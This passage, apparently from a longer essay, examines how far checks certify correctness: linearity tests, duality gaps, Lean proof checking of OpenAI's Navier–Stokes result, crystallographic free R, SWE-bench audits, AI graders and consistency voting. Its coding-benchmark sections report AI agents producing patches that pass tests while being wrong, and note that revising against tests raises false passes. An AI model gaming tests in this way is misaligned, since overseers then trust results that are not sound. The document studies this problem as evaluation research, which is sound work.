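The corresponding linear function disagrees with f on a fraction (1 − c)/2 of the inputs, which is at most ε.

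The function that multiplies two bits, for example, fails the test on 3/8 of all pairs x and y. It equals 1 on only one of its four inputs, so it differs from the zero function on 1/4 of them, which is within the bound.

A program that takes a 100-bit input has about 1.3 × 10³⁰ possible inputs. If it passes 3,000 random linearity tests, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below 0.1%, so it agrees with a linear function on at least 99.9% of those inputs. The number of tests needed doesn't depend on the length of the input.

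The program might still be wrong on the input someone needs. Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld showed how to recover the correct value. To find ℓ(x), choose a random string r and compute f(x + r) + f(r). The strings x + r and r are each uniformly random, so f agrees with ℓ on both with probability at least 1 − 2ε, and the sum is then ℓ(x + r) + ℓ(r) = ℓ(x). With ε = 0.001, this gives the right value at least 99.8% of the time for every x, even one where f(x) is wrong. Repeating with new strings r and taking the majority answer makes an error much less likely.

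Passing the test doesn't show that ℓ is the intended function, since a program that always returns 0 also passes. The corrected values for the n strings that contain a single 1 identify ℓ, because they determine a linear function. The test also requires the program to behave as a fixed function. If its output for x + y could depend on the earlier queries x and y, it could return f(x) + f(y) and pass without being close to any linear function.

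With other kinds of addition, a function with a moderate failure rate may still be far from linear. For example, working modulo a large power of 3, the function that rounds a number to the nearest multiple of 3 fails the test only 2/9 of the time, but it differs from every linear function on at least two thirds of the inputs. If the failure rate ε is below 2/9, the original theorem guarantees that the function differs from some linear function on at most a fraction 2ε of the inputs.

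### Duality gaps

In linear programming, the task is to make a linear total as large as possible subject to linear limits. Suppose a farmer has 100 hectares and can earn $1,000 per hectare from wheat and $999 from barley. With x hectares of wheat and y of barley, the problem is to

maximise 1,000x + 999y, subject to x + y ≤ 100, x ≥ 0 and y ≥ 0.

Pricing the land gives an upper limit on profit. At $1,000 per hectare, neither crop earns more than the price of the land it uses, so no plan can earn more than $100,000. The duality gap is this limit minus the profit of a proposed plan. Growing only barley earns $99,900, so its gap is $100 and it earns at most 0.1% less than the best plan.

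But the best plan is to grow only wheat, so the proposal has the wrong crop on every hectare. The two plans are 141 hectares apart in the Euclidean norm, the largest possible distance between two allowed plans.

The general argument takes one line. Write the problem as maximising c·x subject to Ax ≤ b, with no entry of x negative. Choose a nonnegative price for each limited resource, and let p be the list of prices. If the resources that each activity uses cost at least as much as it earns, then every allowed plan x satisfies

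c·x ≤ p·(Ax) ≤ p·b.

The gap p·b − c·x therefore bounds the loss in the objective. Bounding the distance to the best plan also requires a stability constant. On the farm, each hectare moved from wheat to barley loses $1, so a plan with a gap of $100 could have up to 100 hectares of barley. If barley earned $500 per hectare, a plan with the same gap could have at most 0.2 hectares of barley. If both crops earned $1,000 per hectare, every full planting would be optimal and have the same gap.

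Zuazua's bound for energy-minimising solutions needed the minimum energy, which is usually unknown. Here the prices give a computable limit on the unknown best value. If a best plan exists, some list of prices makes the gap for that plan exactly zero. The inequality holds for any prices that meet the condition, so the prices can come from an untrusted solver and the check needs no secrecy.

### What a proof checker establishes

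A formal proof can also come from an untrusted source. A computer has checked such a proof in full against the rules of logic and the foundations of mathematics (Hales, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, 2026). Lean is the most popular language for formal proofs among mathematicians, according to *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026). Its users can build on Mathlib, a large library of mathematics that Lean has already verified.

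Lean separates finding a proof from checking it. A person or an AI system writes the proof, and Lean converts it into a detailed proof term. A small program called the kernel then checks that the term proves the stated theorem. Freer and Subramanian (2026), in *Lean*, describe the kernel as trusted and the proof terms as untrusted, which makes the design well suited to AI-written proofs.

If the kernel works correctly, its acceptance shows that the formal statement follows from the axioms used. The kernel can have faults of its own. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean, mentions a soundness bug, the kind of fault that can let a checker accept a false statement. The post also warns that AI-written Lean code needs some tests before anyone relies on it. A reader should establish at least three things:

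- Lean accepts the complete code on a computer that the reader controls.
- The proof uses only Lean's standard axioms, and does not use "sorry", a keyword that makes Lean accept a claim without proof.
- The theorem, and every definition it depends on, has the intended meaning.

Software can do most of the work for the first two, but the third requires someone who understands the mathematics, because Lean has no record of what the writer meant.

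Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, show how a definition can go wrong. Let n be the smallest natural number for which x₁ + x₂ = n has no solution in natural numbers, and let r = 1/(n + 1). No such n exists, because x₁ = n and x₂ = 0 is always a solution, so r is undefined. But Mathlib's function for the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 if the set is empty. With that function, n is 0 and r is 1, and Lean accepts a proof that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. The formal theorem is true, but it is about a number that is undefined in the original text.

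### OpenAI's forced Navier–Stokes proof

OpenAI's *Finite time blowup for Navier–Stokes*, published in September 2026, proves that a smooth external force can make a solution of the Navier–Stokes equations blow up. Such a force exists for every positive viscosity, and it acts only in a bounded region and for a limited time. The fluid starts at rest, and its maximum speed grows without bound as time approaches 1, although its kinetic energy stays bounded.

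The force is a residual. One can substitute any incompressible flow into the unforced equations and define the force as whatever is left over. The flow then satisfies the forced equations exactly, much as Wilkinson treated a computed answer as the exact solution of a different problem. This alone proves nothing of interest. The hard part is finding a flow whose speed becomes infinite while the residual and all its derivatives stay finite.

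OpenAI's flow is a vortex that shrinks into an ever thinner column. Whenever the remaining time falls by a factor of 100, the core's greatest speeds rise slightly more than tenfold, but its volume shrinks so fast that its energy falls by a factor of about 9 or 10. In a ring around the core, the vortex leaves a residual that becomes infinite. The proof adds rapid oscillations whose average effect on the fluid's momentum cancels the infinite part, then makes further corrections until the residual is smooth.

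According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), a group of about 10,000 AI agents found the proof, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write and verify a Lean version. The accompanying repository, *NavierStokesAndEuler*, identifies the Lean theorems as statements C and D of the official prize problem, which cover fluid in unlimited space and fluid whose motion repeats periodically in space. It also supports an independent check with a tool called Comparator.

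The theorem is therefore proved as formalised, and the formalised statement matches the official one. That does not guarantee that it settles the question people cared about. Howlett reported in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that most experts had in mind a fluid with no external force, and that some saw the force as a loophole. The official wording of 2000 explicitly allows a force in statement C, so a perfect translation into Lean would preserve the loophole. The agents did not have to discover it, since OpenAI had assigned statements C and D to some of the groups. Three mathematicians soon proved that OpenAI's method could not work without a force, and the unforced proof of November used a different method.

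Formal proofs of this length were impractical until recently. Cook (2026), in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, starts from a 2005 estimate that formalising one page of an undergraduate textbook takes 40 hours. Assuming that a page of research takes 20 times as long, he estimates that the 166-page paper would take 132,800 hours of human work. The formalisation took 17 hours on an unstated amount of hardware, so comparing the two times exaggerates the saving in cost. But writing the formal proof is no longer the slow part, so the human work of reading its statement and definitions matters relatively more.

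### Do the Lean and prose proofs match?

A month after OpenAI's announcement, Bastounis and colleagues argued that the Lean code does not faithfully translate the paper's proof and so gives no assurance that the proof is sound.

The polynomial p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. A faulty proof of this factorises p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which gives −1 at x = 0, but p(0) = 1. ChatGPT, asked to write this proof in Lean, used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted the result even though the original proof was wrong. The same can happen whenever an AI system revises its code until Lean accepts it, because Lean checks only whether the code proves the theorem, not whether it follows the original proof.

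In the Navier–Stokes proof, they describe two mismatches. One concerns the equation

(√2 − 1) ∂φ/∂y₁ + ∂φ/∂y₂ = F,

where F is smooth, repeats in both directions and has an average of zero. To bound the first m derivatives of the solution φ, the paper uses m + 4 derivatives of F, but the Lean code uses m + 5.

The paper's bound is nevertheless correct, and its proof is short. Split F into waves, each with a frequency vector k. Up to constant factors:

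- having m + 4 bounded derivatives limits the size of F's wave to (1 + |k|)^−(m+4);
- solving the equation multiplies the wave by at most 1 + |k|;
- taking m derivatives multiplies it by at most (1 + |k|)^m.

The result is at most (1 + |k|)⁻³, and these terms have a finite sum over all frequencies in two dimensions. The Lean proof uses the fourth power, which is more than it needs. F has derivatives of every order, so the extra one is available, and the complete Lean proof shows that the theorem doesn't depend on the sharper bound.

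The other mismatch is in a step showing that two solutions with the same force and starting state must be identical. Let A measure the slope of their difference in a region of size R, and let B measure the size of the difference itself. For large A and B, the main term in the bound on the effect of pressure is B^(3/2)/R in the paper and AB^(1/2)/R in Lean. Bastounis and colleagues call the two bounds hard to compare, but the paper also bounds B in terms of A, which makes both terms at most of order A^(3/2)/R. The two bounds therefore probably serve the same purpose in the proof as R grows.

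Neither example reveals an error in the paper's proof, and Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that there is one. They accept that the Lean code shows the theorem to be correct, and Quanta Magazine reported that the Lean check gave mathematicians confidence in the result. Their objection does not affect whether a forced flow can blow up, but it matters to readers who want to learn the method from the paper or use one of its intermediate results elsewhere. Those readers have to check the prose as carefully as any other proof.

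Writing the prose from the Lean proof would help, because a reader who doubted a step could look up a verified version of it. Bastounis and colleagues reply, correctly, that this translation would need checking too.

They also prove that no program can decide, for every mathematical text, whether its definitions make sense and a faithful translation exists. This doesn't prevent a faithful translation of a particular text. A cautious translator could define "the smallest n" only after proving that such an n exists, and Mathlib has a version of the definition that requires this proof. Such a translator would sometimes reject a meaningful text, but it would not make the mistake with r.

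Better evidence for their concern comes from Meta, which announced in spring 2026 that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean. Meta claimed to have formalised 56% of the target statements in one of the books, but Jack McCarthy, a Lean user, could not find a single formalised statement there without a fatal error. He and other Lean users criticised particular parts of the project, so their findings don't establish an error rate for all 26 books. But the faults here were in the statements themselves, where Lean cannot detect them, and Meta had relied mainly on other AI systems to check that the translations were faithful.

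Mistakes of this kind can spread if later work uses the same definitions. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) supports a large, coordinated effort to formalise mathematics, but warns that doing it badly would probably cause lasting damage.

### The withdrawn manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 mathematical problems. It withdrew three the next day. Retraction Watch's roundup *‘Give this paper a good review’* attributes the withdrawals to a sign error that invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction used in the other two. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, in some cases to repair proofs or correct statements.

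About 45% of the 722 papers came with Lean code, but none of the three withdrawn ones did, according to Xena. The withdrawals therefore don't count against Lean, but they are only weak evidence for it, because a single error caused all three and about 55% of the papers had no Lean code anyway. A better reason for confidence in Lean is that a correctly working kernel rejects a proof that depends on a false step. The prose may still contain a sign error that the AI system corrected when it wrote the Lean version, as ChatGPT did with the cubic.

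A paper can also have Lean code that doesn't check its main result. theHigherGeometer (2026), an account on the social network Mastodon, quotes Xena's finding that for about 38 of 290 theorems with Lean code, the code does not state the main theorem. One of these papers presents OpenAI's proof of Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem from 1960, but the main theorem in the Lean code is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper, so the code does not confirm the full result. OpenAI had not claimed that it did, but a reader who knew only that Lean accepts the paper's code could easily assume that Lean had verified the conjecture.

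## Tests and graders with no known error bound

Freivalds' check has a proof that limits how often a wrong product passes. Most checks people rely on have no such proof, and the evidence that a passing answer is right comes only from experience.

Protein crystallography has a well-studied example. A crystallographer fires X-rays at a crystal and measures the amplitudes F of thousands of scattered waves, called reflections. A proposed arrangement of atoms predicts what each amplitude should be, and the R value compares the two:

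R = Σ|F_measured − F_predicted| / ΣF_measured.

R is a relative residual, typically about 0.20 for published protein structures. The measurements do not record the phases of the waves, so a crystallographer cannot calculate the structure from them directly. Instead, the crystallographer builds a model, and a program moves its atoms to lower R.

In 1995 Gerard Kleywegt and Alwyn Jones deliberately built a protein model with the chain of amino acids running through the crystal in the wrong direction. After refinement its R value was 0.21, which looked respectable. The free R value, which is calculated the same way but on reflections kept out of the refinement, was 0.62. A typical free R is about 0.25, and atoms placed at random would give about 0.59.

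A model with enough adjustable numbers can fit its data without being right, as a PINN can at its collocation points. Held-out data expose this because the fitting program could not adjust the model to match them. But no theorem converts a free R of 0.25 into a limit on how far the atoms are from their true positions, and the check works only if the held-out data are independent of the data used for fitting. *Analysis of errors in the structure determination of MsbA* examines wrong structures of a bacterial transport protein whose free R looked reasonable for such low-resolution data. The researchers who produced those structures had fitted several copies of the model at once. They had also picked the held-out reflections at random, but the crystal contained near-identical copies of the protein, so these reflections were not independent of the ones used for fitting.

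### Code that passes its tests

Benchmarks for AI coding agents also use held-out checks. SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems that users reported in open-source Python projects. An agent writes a patch (a change to the code) without seeing the tests, and the patch counts as correct if it passes them.

Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, examined 877 passing patches from three agents. The benchmark runs only the test files that the human developers changed when they fixed the problem. The team ran all of each project's tests and found that 68 patches (7.8%) had broken something else. They then had a language model write tests to distinguish each patch from the human fix, and found a difference in behaviour for 29.6% of the patches. A difference is not necessarily a fault, so they inspected 77 of these patches by hand. They judged 22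 wrong and 4 right, and could not decide about the other 51. The share of wrong patches in this sample could therefore be anywhere from 29% to 95%.

One of the wrong patches was for a mathematics library that rejected ordinary points, but only when a certain setting was off, with the message that imaginary coordinates are not allowed. The human fix corrected the check. The agent's patch skipped the check whenever the setting was off, so the library accepted ordinary points again but also accepted imaginary ones. The benchmark had no test with an imaginary point.

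A patch can also work and still be unacceptable. For *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), the evaluation organisation METR asked four maintainers of three of these projects to review 296 AI-written patches and 47 human patches that the projects had accepted years earlier, without knowing which were which. The maintainers approved only 68% of the human patches, so METR divided the approval rate for AI patches by 0.68. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected about half of the passing AI patches, some for poor style and others because they did not work or broke other code. The agents had no chance to respond to comments, as a human contributor would, and the newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5.

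*TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) audited 4,487 passing attempts on five benchmarks by newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6. For each attempt, an AI agent listed the task's requirements, looked for one that the code might violate, and wrote a test for it. The benchmark's reference solution had to pass this test. If the attempt failed it, a second agent decided whether the task description required the tested behaviour. This process refuted 1,545 attempts, or 34.4%. The other attempts may still have faults that the search missed.

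Some tests are much more reliable. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) checked 216 patches for short programming problems against the full hidden tests on the website LeetCode. All the patches had passed the available tests but differed from the reference solution, and only four failed the hidden tests. The available tests came from programming contests, where organisers write tests to catch plausible wrong answers.

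### How often a pass is right

These audits report the share of passing answers that are wrong, which depends on how hard the tasks are as well as how good the tests are. Suppose a test passes every right answer and 1% of wrong ones. If 5% of 10,000 attempts are right, 500 right answers and 95 wrong ones pass, so 16% of passing answers are wrong. If only 0.1% of attempts are right, 10 right answers and about 100 wrong ones pass, so about 91% of passing answers are wrong.

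Let s be the share of right answers that pass and f the share of wrong answers that pass, called the false-pass rate. Then

odds that a passing answer is right = (s/f) × odds that an attempt is right.

The test multiplies the odds by 100 on both tasks, from 1:19 to 100:19 on the easier one and from 1:999 to 100:999 on the harder one. On the harder task it is still useful, but only as a filter. An expert looking for a right answer would read about 11 passing attempts instead of 1,000 unfiltered ones. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) studies filters of this kind, which must also avoid discarding the few valid solutions.

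Retrying until an attempt passes does not make the pass more trustworthy. If the attempts are independent, the first one to pass on the harder task is right 9% of the time, however many failed before it. A single attempt passes 1.1% of the time. With up to 100 attempts, the chance of a pass rises to 67%, which includes a 6% chance of a right answer and a 61% chance of a wrong one.

Retrying can even lower the reliability of a set of results. Suppose half the tasks are the easier kind and half are the harder kind. If the agent attempts each task once, 72% of passes are correct, because most of them come from the easier tasks. If it keeps trying until every task has a pass, the figure falls to 47%, because half of the passes now come from the harder tasks.

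Attempts are not independent if the agent sees the test results and revises its code to suit them. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which agents revised their patches against model-written tests. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the number of passing patches rose by 22, from 229 to 251, but the number of those that failed the hidden tests also rose by 14, from 50 to 64. The figures for GPT-4o were similar.

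The results of Yao and colleagues read differently depending on whether one looks at the false-pass rate or the share of passes that are wrong. On SWE-bench Verified, 195 attempts failed the tests, and 61 passed but were wrong according to the audit. The false-pass rate is therefore 61 out of 256 wrong attempts, or 24%. The last column of the table gives this rate for each benchmark.

| Benchmark | Attempts | Passed | Passed but refuted | Refuted share of passes | Implied false-pass rate |
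|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 1,000 | 805 | 61 | 7.6% | 24% |
| SkillsBench | 85 | 55 | 10 | 18.2% | 25% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 1,462 | 751 | 219 | 29.2% | 24% |
| DeepSWE | 6,236 | 2,848 | 1,240 | 43.5% | 27% |
| SWE-Marathon | 79 | 28 | 15 | 53.6% | 23% |

The share of passes that the audit refuted varies sevenfold, but the implied false-pass rate, the share of wrong answers that pass, hardly varies. SWE-Marathon's tests may be no weaker than SWE-bench Verified's. Its tasks are harder, so wrong answers make up a larger share of its passes. The calculation assumes that the tests never reject a right answer and that the audit found every wrong pass, and two of the samples are small. If the false-pass rate were 25% on tasks where only 5% of attempts are right, about 17% of passes would be right.

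Older repair programs worked under similar conditions. Wu and colleagues cite a collection of 1,988 patches that one such program produced. All of them passed the tests, but only 83 were correct.

### AI graders

Many answers, such as essays and proofs, have no tests to run, so developers often ask a language model to grade them. How well this works depends largely on whether the grader is given the correct answer. In *KCSAT-ML* (2026), GPT-5 graded answers to Korean university entrance questions with the official answers supplied. A simple program could also check 70,431 of these answers, and it agreed with GPT-5 on 99.31% of them. Without an official answer, a grader has to solve the problem itself. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (Zhang, Gondara and Novikova, 2026) summarises research by Krumdick and colleagues, which found that such graders agree with experts mainly on questions they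 could have answered correctly.

Proofs are hard to grade because a proof can follow the usual form and still have a gap in its logic. In *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026), 48 experts and seven AI graders assessed the same set of more than 1,300 AI-written proofs of university-level problems. The experts passed 67.7% of the proofs, and GPT-5.2 Pro, the strongest AI grader, passed a similar share, 74.1%. But it passed 38% of the proofs that the experts failed, and its overall pass rate implies that it passed about 91% of those they accepted. A pass from this grader therefore multiplies the odds that a proof is sound by only about 2.4.

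GPT-5.2 Pro's error rates as a grader may be acceptable when most proofs are sound. Over the whole collection, about 83% of the proofs it passed were correct. But the experts accepted only 15.8% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's graph theory proofs. If GPT-5.2 Pro's error rates were the same on those, only about 31% of the proofs it passed would be correct. Error rates probably differ between fields, since the graders tended to be too generous in combinatorics and too harsh in complex analysis, where experts accept routine steps without a full derivation.

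A grader's average can be close to the experts' even when it misgrades many answers, because scoring some too high can offset scoring others too low. DeepSeek-V3's pass rate of 72.2% was the closest to the experts', but it passed 39.6% of the proofs they had failed and failed 12.3% of those they had accepted. In *GTBench* (2026), an AI grader and human experts gave GPT-5 nearly the same score on graph theory proofs, 82% and 81%, although they agreed only moderately on individual answers. The experts also agreed only moderately with one another. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026), two human graders agreed with each other more than any AI grader agreed with them on 48 Olympiad solutions into which people had inserted errors.

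Graders do better when the question is simpler. *SciIntBench* (2026) tests whether AI systems follow the norms of research integrity, and its two AI graders each agreed with the majority of three people on about 91% of responses. Agreement was lowest when the prompt disguised its purpose. *SoundnessBench* (2026) asked models a harder question, whether a research proposal is sound. The open model Llama 3.3 passed every sound proposal but also 94.6% of the unsound ones, so a pass multiplied the odds that a proposal was sound by only 1.06. A stricter prompt raised the factor to about 1.7, but the model then rejected a quarter of the sound proposals.

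### Agreement without an answer key

If nobody knows the right answer, one can still check whether a system's answers are consistent with each other. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) did this with forecasts. The probabilities that an event will and will not happen should add up to 1, and rewording a question should not change the answer.

When forecasts break a consistency rule, such as the rule that the probabilities of an event and its opposite sum to 1, the amount by which they break it is a residual. If a model gives an event a probability of 0.7 and its opposite 0.5, the sum is too high by 0.2, so at least one of the forecasts is wrong by 0.1 or more. But a model that answers 0.5 to everything passes this check, even though it is wrong by almost 0.5 about events that are almost certain. The residual therefore gives a lower bound on the error but no upper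 bound, because the inf-sup condition has no counterpart here.

The most common consistency check is to ask a model the same question many times and trust the answer if most of the replies match. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 replies to difficult science and mathematics questions. Agreement correlated with correctness in every setting, but only weakly to moderately (0.20 to 0.59). When at least 80% of GPT-4.1's replies to a science question matched, the majority answer was still wrong 48% of the time. Newer models have the same weakness. Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 several versions of each finance question. Of the wrong answers, 60% had a consistency score of at least 0.8, and most of these were identical in every version.

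In that study, filtering by consistency still cut the error rate from 8.7% to 5.8% while keeping 90% of the answers. Taking more samples cannot remove the remaining errors if the model is more likely to give a particular wrong answer than the right one. For example, if each reply is right with probability 0.4 and otherwise gives the same wrong answer, a majority vote of three independent replies is right only 35% of the time, and larger votes do worse. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) notes that majority voting can reduce accuracy on hard questions.

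Agreement between different models is better evidence than agreement between repeated samples from one model, because different models' errors overlap less. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) compared programs that several models had written for the same task. When all the programs gave the same outputs on a shared set of inputs, they passed held-out tests 95.2% of the time, compared with 52.9% when the outputs differed. The correlation between errors was 0.68 for repeated samples from one model and 0.47 for models from different families, so even errors from different families are far from independent. Zhang and colleagues found 159 questions on which both of their models were consistently wrong, when independent errors would have produced about 45.

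### How far the comparison with conditioning goes

Comparing a hard task to an ill-conditioned problem is more accurate in some respects than in others. A hard task can seem ill-conditioned because we learn so little about it from a pass.

The counterpart of well-posedness here is that the task must determine what counts as a right answer, and often it doesn't. Wu and colleagues reviewed earlier research and found a study in which five professional developers judged each of 189 patches, and all five agreed on only 118. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro are broken. Some have tests that require details the task never mentioned, and others have descriptions that contradict the tests. No answer can satisfy both a description and tests that contradict it, so Hadamard's existence condition also fails for those tasks.

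The usual way of testing AI graders reduces several human ratings to a single correct one, even when a task has more than one right answer. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025) shows that this method can select a grader that performs up to 34% worse than the one an alternative method would choose.

Choosing a norm corresponds to deciding how to weigh different faults. A program that fails on one input in a million has a tiny average error, but its largest error is as bad as possible. Twenty-five patches to the web framework Django handled text database passwords correctly but not numeric ones. The fault is small when measured by the number of users affected, but the patches fail completely for anyone with a numeric password. Maintainers use another measure when they reject working code because it is hard to read.

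Tests have no general equivalent of the stability constant. For Ax = b, the inverse matrix limits the error of any answer with a given residual. No finite set of tests does this for programs in general, because a program can store the expected outputs and return wrong answers for every other input. A bound requires some restriction on the program. For example, if it must compute a polynomial of degree at most 3, four exact values at different points determine the polynomial. Ordinary software has no such restriction, and changing one character of its code can change its output for every input.

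The factor s/f takes the constant's place, but it multiplies odds instead of limiting the size of an error. It is also an average over the answers a particular system produces, whereas a condition number is a property of the problem and covers the worst case. Two systems can therefore have different false-pass rates on the same task with the same tests. Training a system to pass the tests can raise its false-pass rate, since training favours any answer that passes, even a wrong one.

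For estimating a success rate instead of judging a single answer, the comparison becomes exact. If a share p of attempts is right, then

pass rate = sp + f(1 − p) = f + (s − f)p.

This is a linear equation for p, and its stability constant is 1/(s − f). The constant is 1.01 for the test that passes 1% of wrong answers, about 1.9 for GPT-5.2 Pro as a grader of proofs, and about 18.5 for Llama 3.3 with its standard prompt. With Llama 3.3, an error of one percentage point in the measured pass rate therefore becomes an error of about 18.5 points in the estimated success rate.

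### Ranking systems

People often use a benchmark only to decide which of two systems is better, and an imperfect test may be good enough for that. If s and f are the same for both systems and s is larger than f, then by the last equation the better system has the higher pass rate. With s = 1 and f = 0.25, a true gap of 10 points appears as a 7.5-point gap in pass rates.

There is good evidence that tests with no known error bound can often still rank systems correctly. The three agents in the 2025 study by Wang, Pradel and Liu scored 62.2%, 60.2% and 53.0% on the official tests. Their scores fell to 57.0%, 55.6% and 49.2% on each project's full tests, but their order stayed the same. METR likewise says its results are no reason to stop comparing models with benchmarks. Even some consistency checks can rank systems. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) found that checks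 on conditional probabilities tracked forecasting accuracy closely across forecasters, though other checks did not.

An AI grader can also put answers in roughly the right order while giving them the wrong scores. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, compared its AI grader with three experts in chemical and biological safety. The grader's ranking of 50 responses by how well they resisted misuse had a correlation of 0.78 with the experts' ranking, but its scores were 24 points higher on average. Such a grader could help compare two systems, but not decide whether either meets a fixed safety threshold.

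Rankings become unreliable when the systems' scores are close. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) wrote extra tests for SWE-bench Verified, partly by inventing plausible wrong patches and checking that the tests caught them. The new tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 previously passing patches from the top 30 agents. The leader's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which put it in fifth place, while the runner-up fell from 77.4% to 65.4% and took the lead. The original leader lost 4.6 points more than the runner-up, which was enough to reverse a 1.4-point lead but would not have reversed a 20-point one.

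The new ranking is also open to doubt, because extra tests can be too strict. The SWE-ABS team found, as Wu and colleagues note, that its first version of the tests for 53 of the 500 tasks required behaviour that was incidental to the human fix. The team corrected or removed those tests before computing the new scores.

### Estimating the missing link

Without a proved bound, one can still estimate how often passing answers are correct. The simplest method is to draw a random sample of passing answers and have experts judge them without knowing which system produced them. If 20 of 100 are wrong, the share of all passing answers that are wrong is probably between 13% and 29%. Mixing in work already known to be good, as METR did, shows how much of the rejection rate comes from the experts' strictness.

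Experts can also judge a sample of answers that failed. The two samples together give estimates of s and f, and rearranging the equation for the pass rate gives the true success rate:

p = (pass rate − f)/(s − f).

Suppose GPT-5.2 Pro grades a new system's proofs and passes 60% of them. In the expert comparison, it passed 38% of incorrect proofs (f = 0.38) and 91% of correct ones (s = 0.91), so the system's estimated success rate is about 41%. If the audit was small and established only that f lies between 0.33 and 0.43 and s between 0.88 and 0.94, the success rate could be anywhere from 33% to 49%. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds such limits on f and s into the estimate and lets them differ between groups of answers.

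Since 1/(s − f) multiplies any uncertainty, a grader that usually agrees with experts may still be little help. If 95% of answers are right, a grader that passes everything agrees with the experts 95% of the time, but s and f are both 1, so the formula divides by zero. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) finds that high accuracy alone does not make an AI grader useful for auditing. In these experiments, a model's stated confidence was unreliable as a probability but helped in deciding how to divide the answers into groups for human checking.

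An estimate of this kind describes particular systems on particular tasks. If an audit of the 1% test finds that 16% of passes are wrong on tasks where 5% of attempts are right, the figure for the same test rises to 91% on tasks where 0.1% are right. It is therefore safer to reuse s and f on new tasks than to reuse the share of passes that are wrong. The table of five benchmarks suggests that f can be fairly stable across tasks when the systems and the type of test are similar.

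But s and f can change too. Wu and colleagues describe a method for detecting wrong patches that kept all 29 correct patches in one collection but rejected 16 of 194 patches written by human developers. Other researchers retested nine such methods on the collection of 1,988 patches. The methods that relied on similarity or machine learning did worse than they had on the patches used to develop them. A new AI system may also make mistakes that no earlier system made.

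When an audit finds wrong patches that passed the tests, writing new tests to catch them solves only part of the problem. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) found 484 such patches in SWE-Gym, a collection of training tasks for coding agents. The new tests caught 264 of them. The researchers could not add a test for 81 tasks, mostly because the human fix was the only passing patch not known to be wrong. Without a second good patch, they could not tell whether a new test would reject valid solutions that differed from the human fix.
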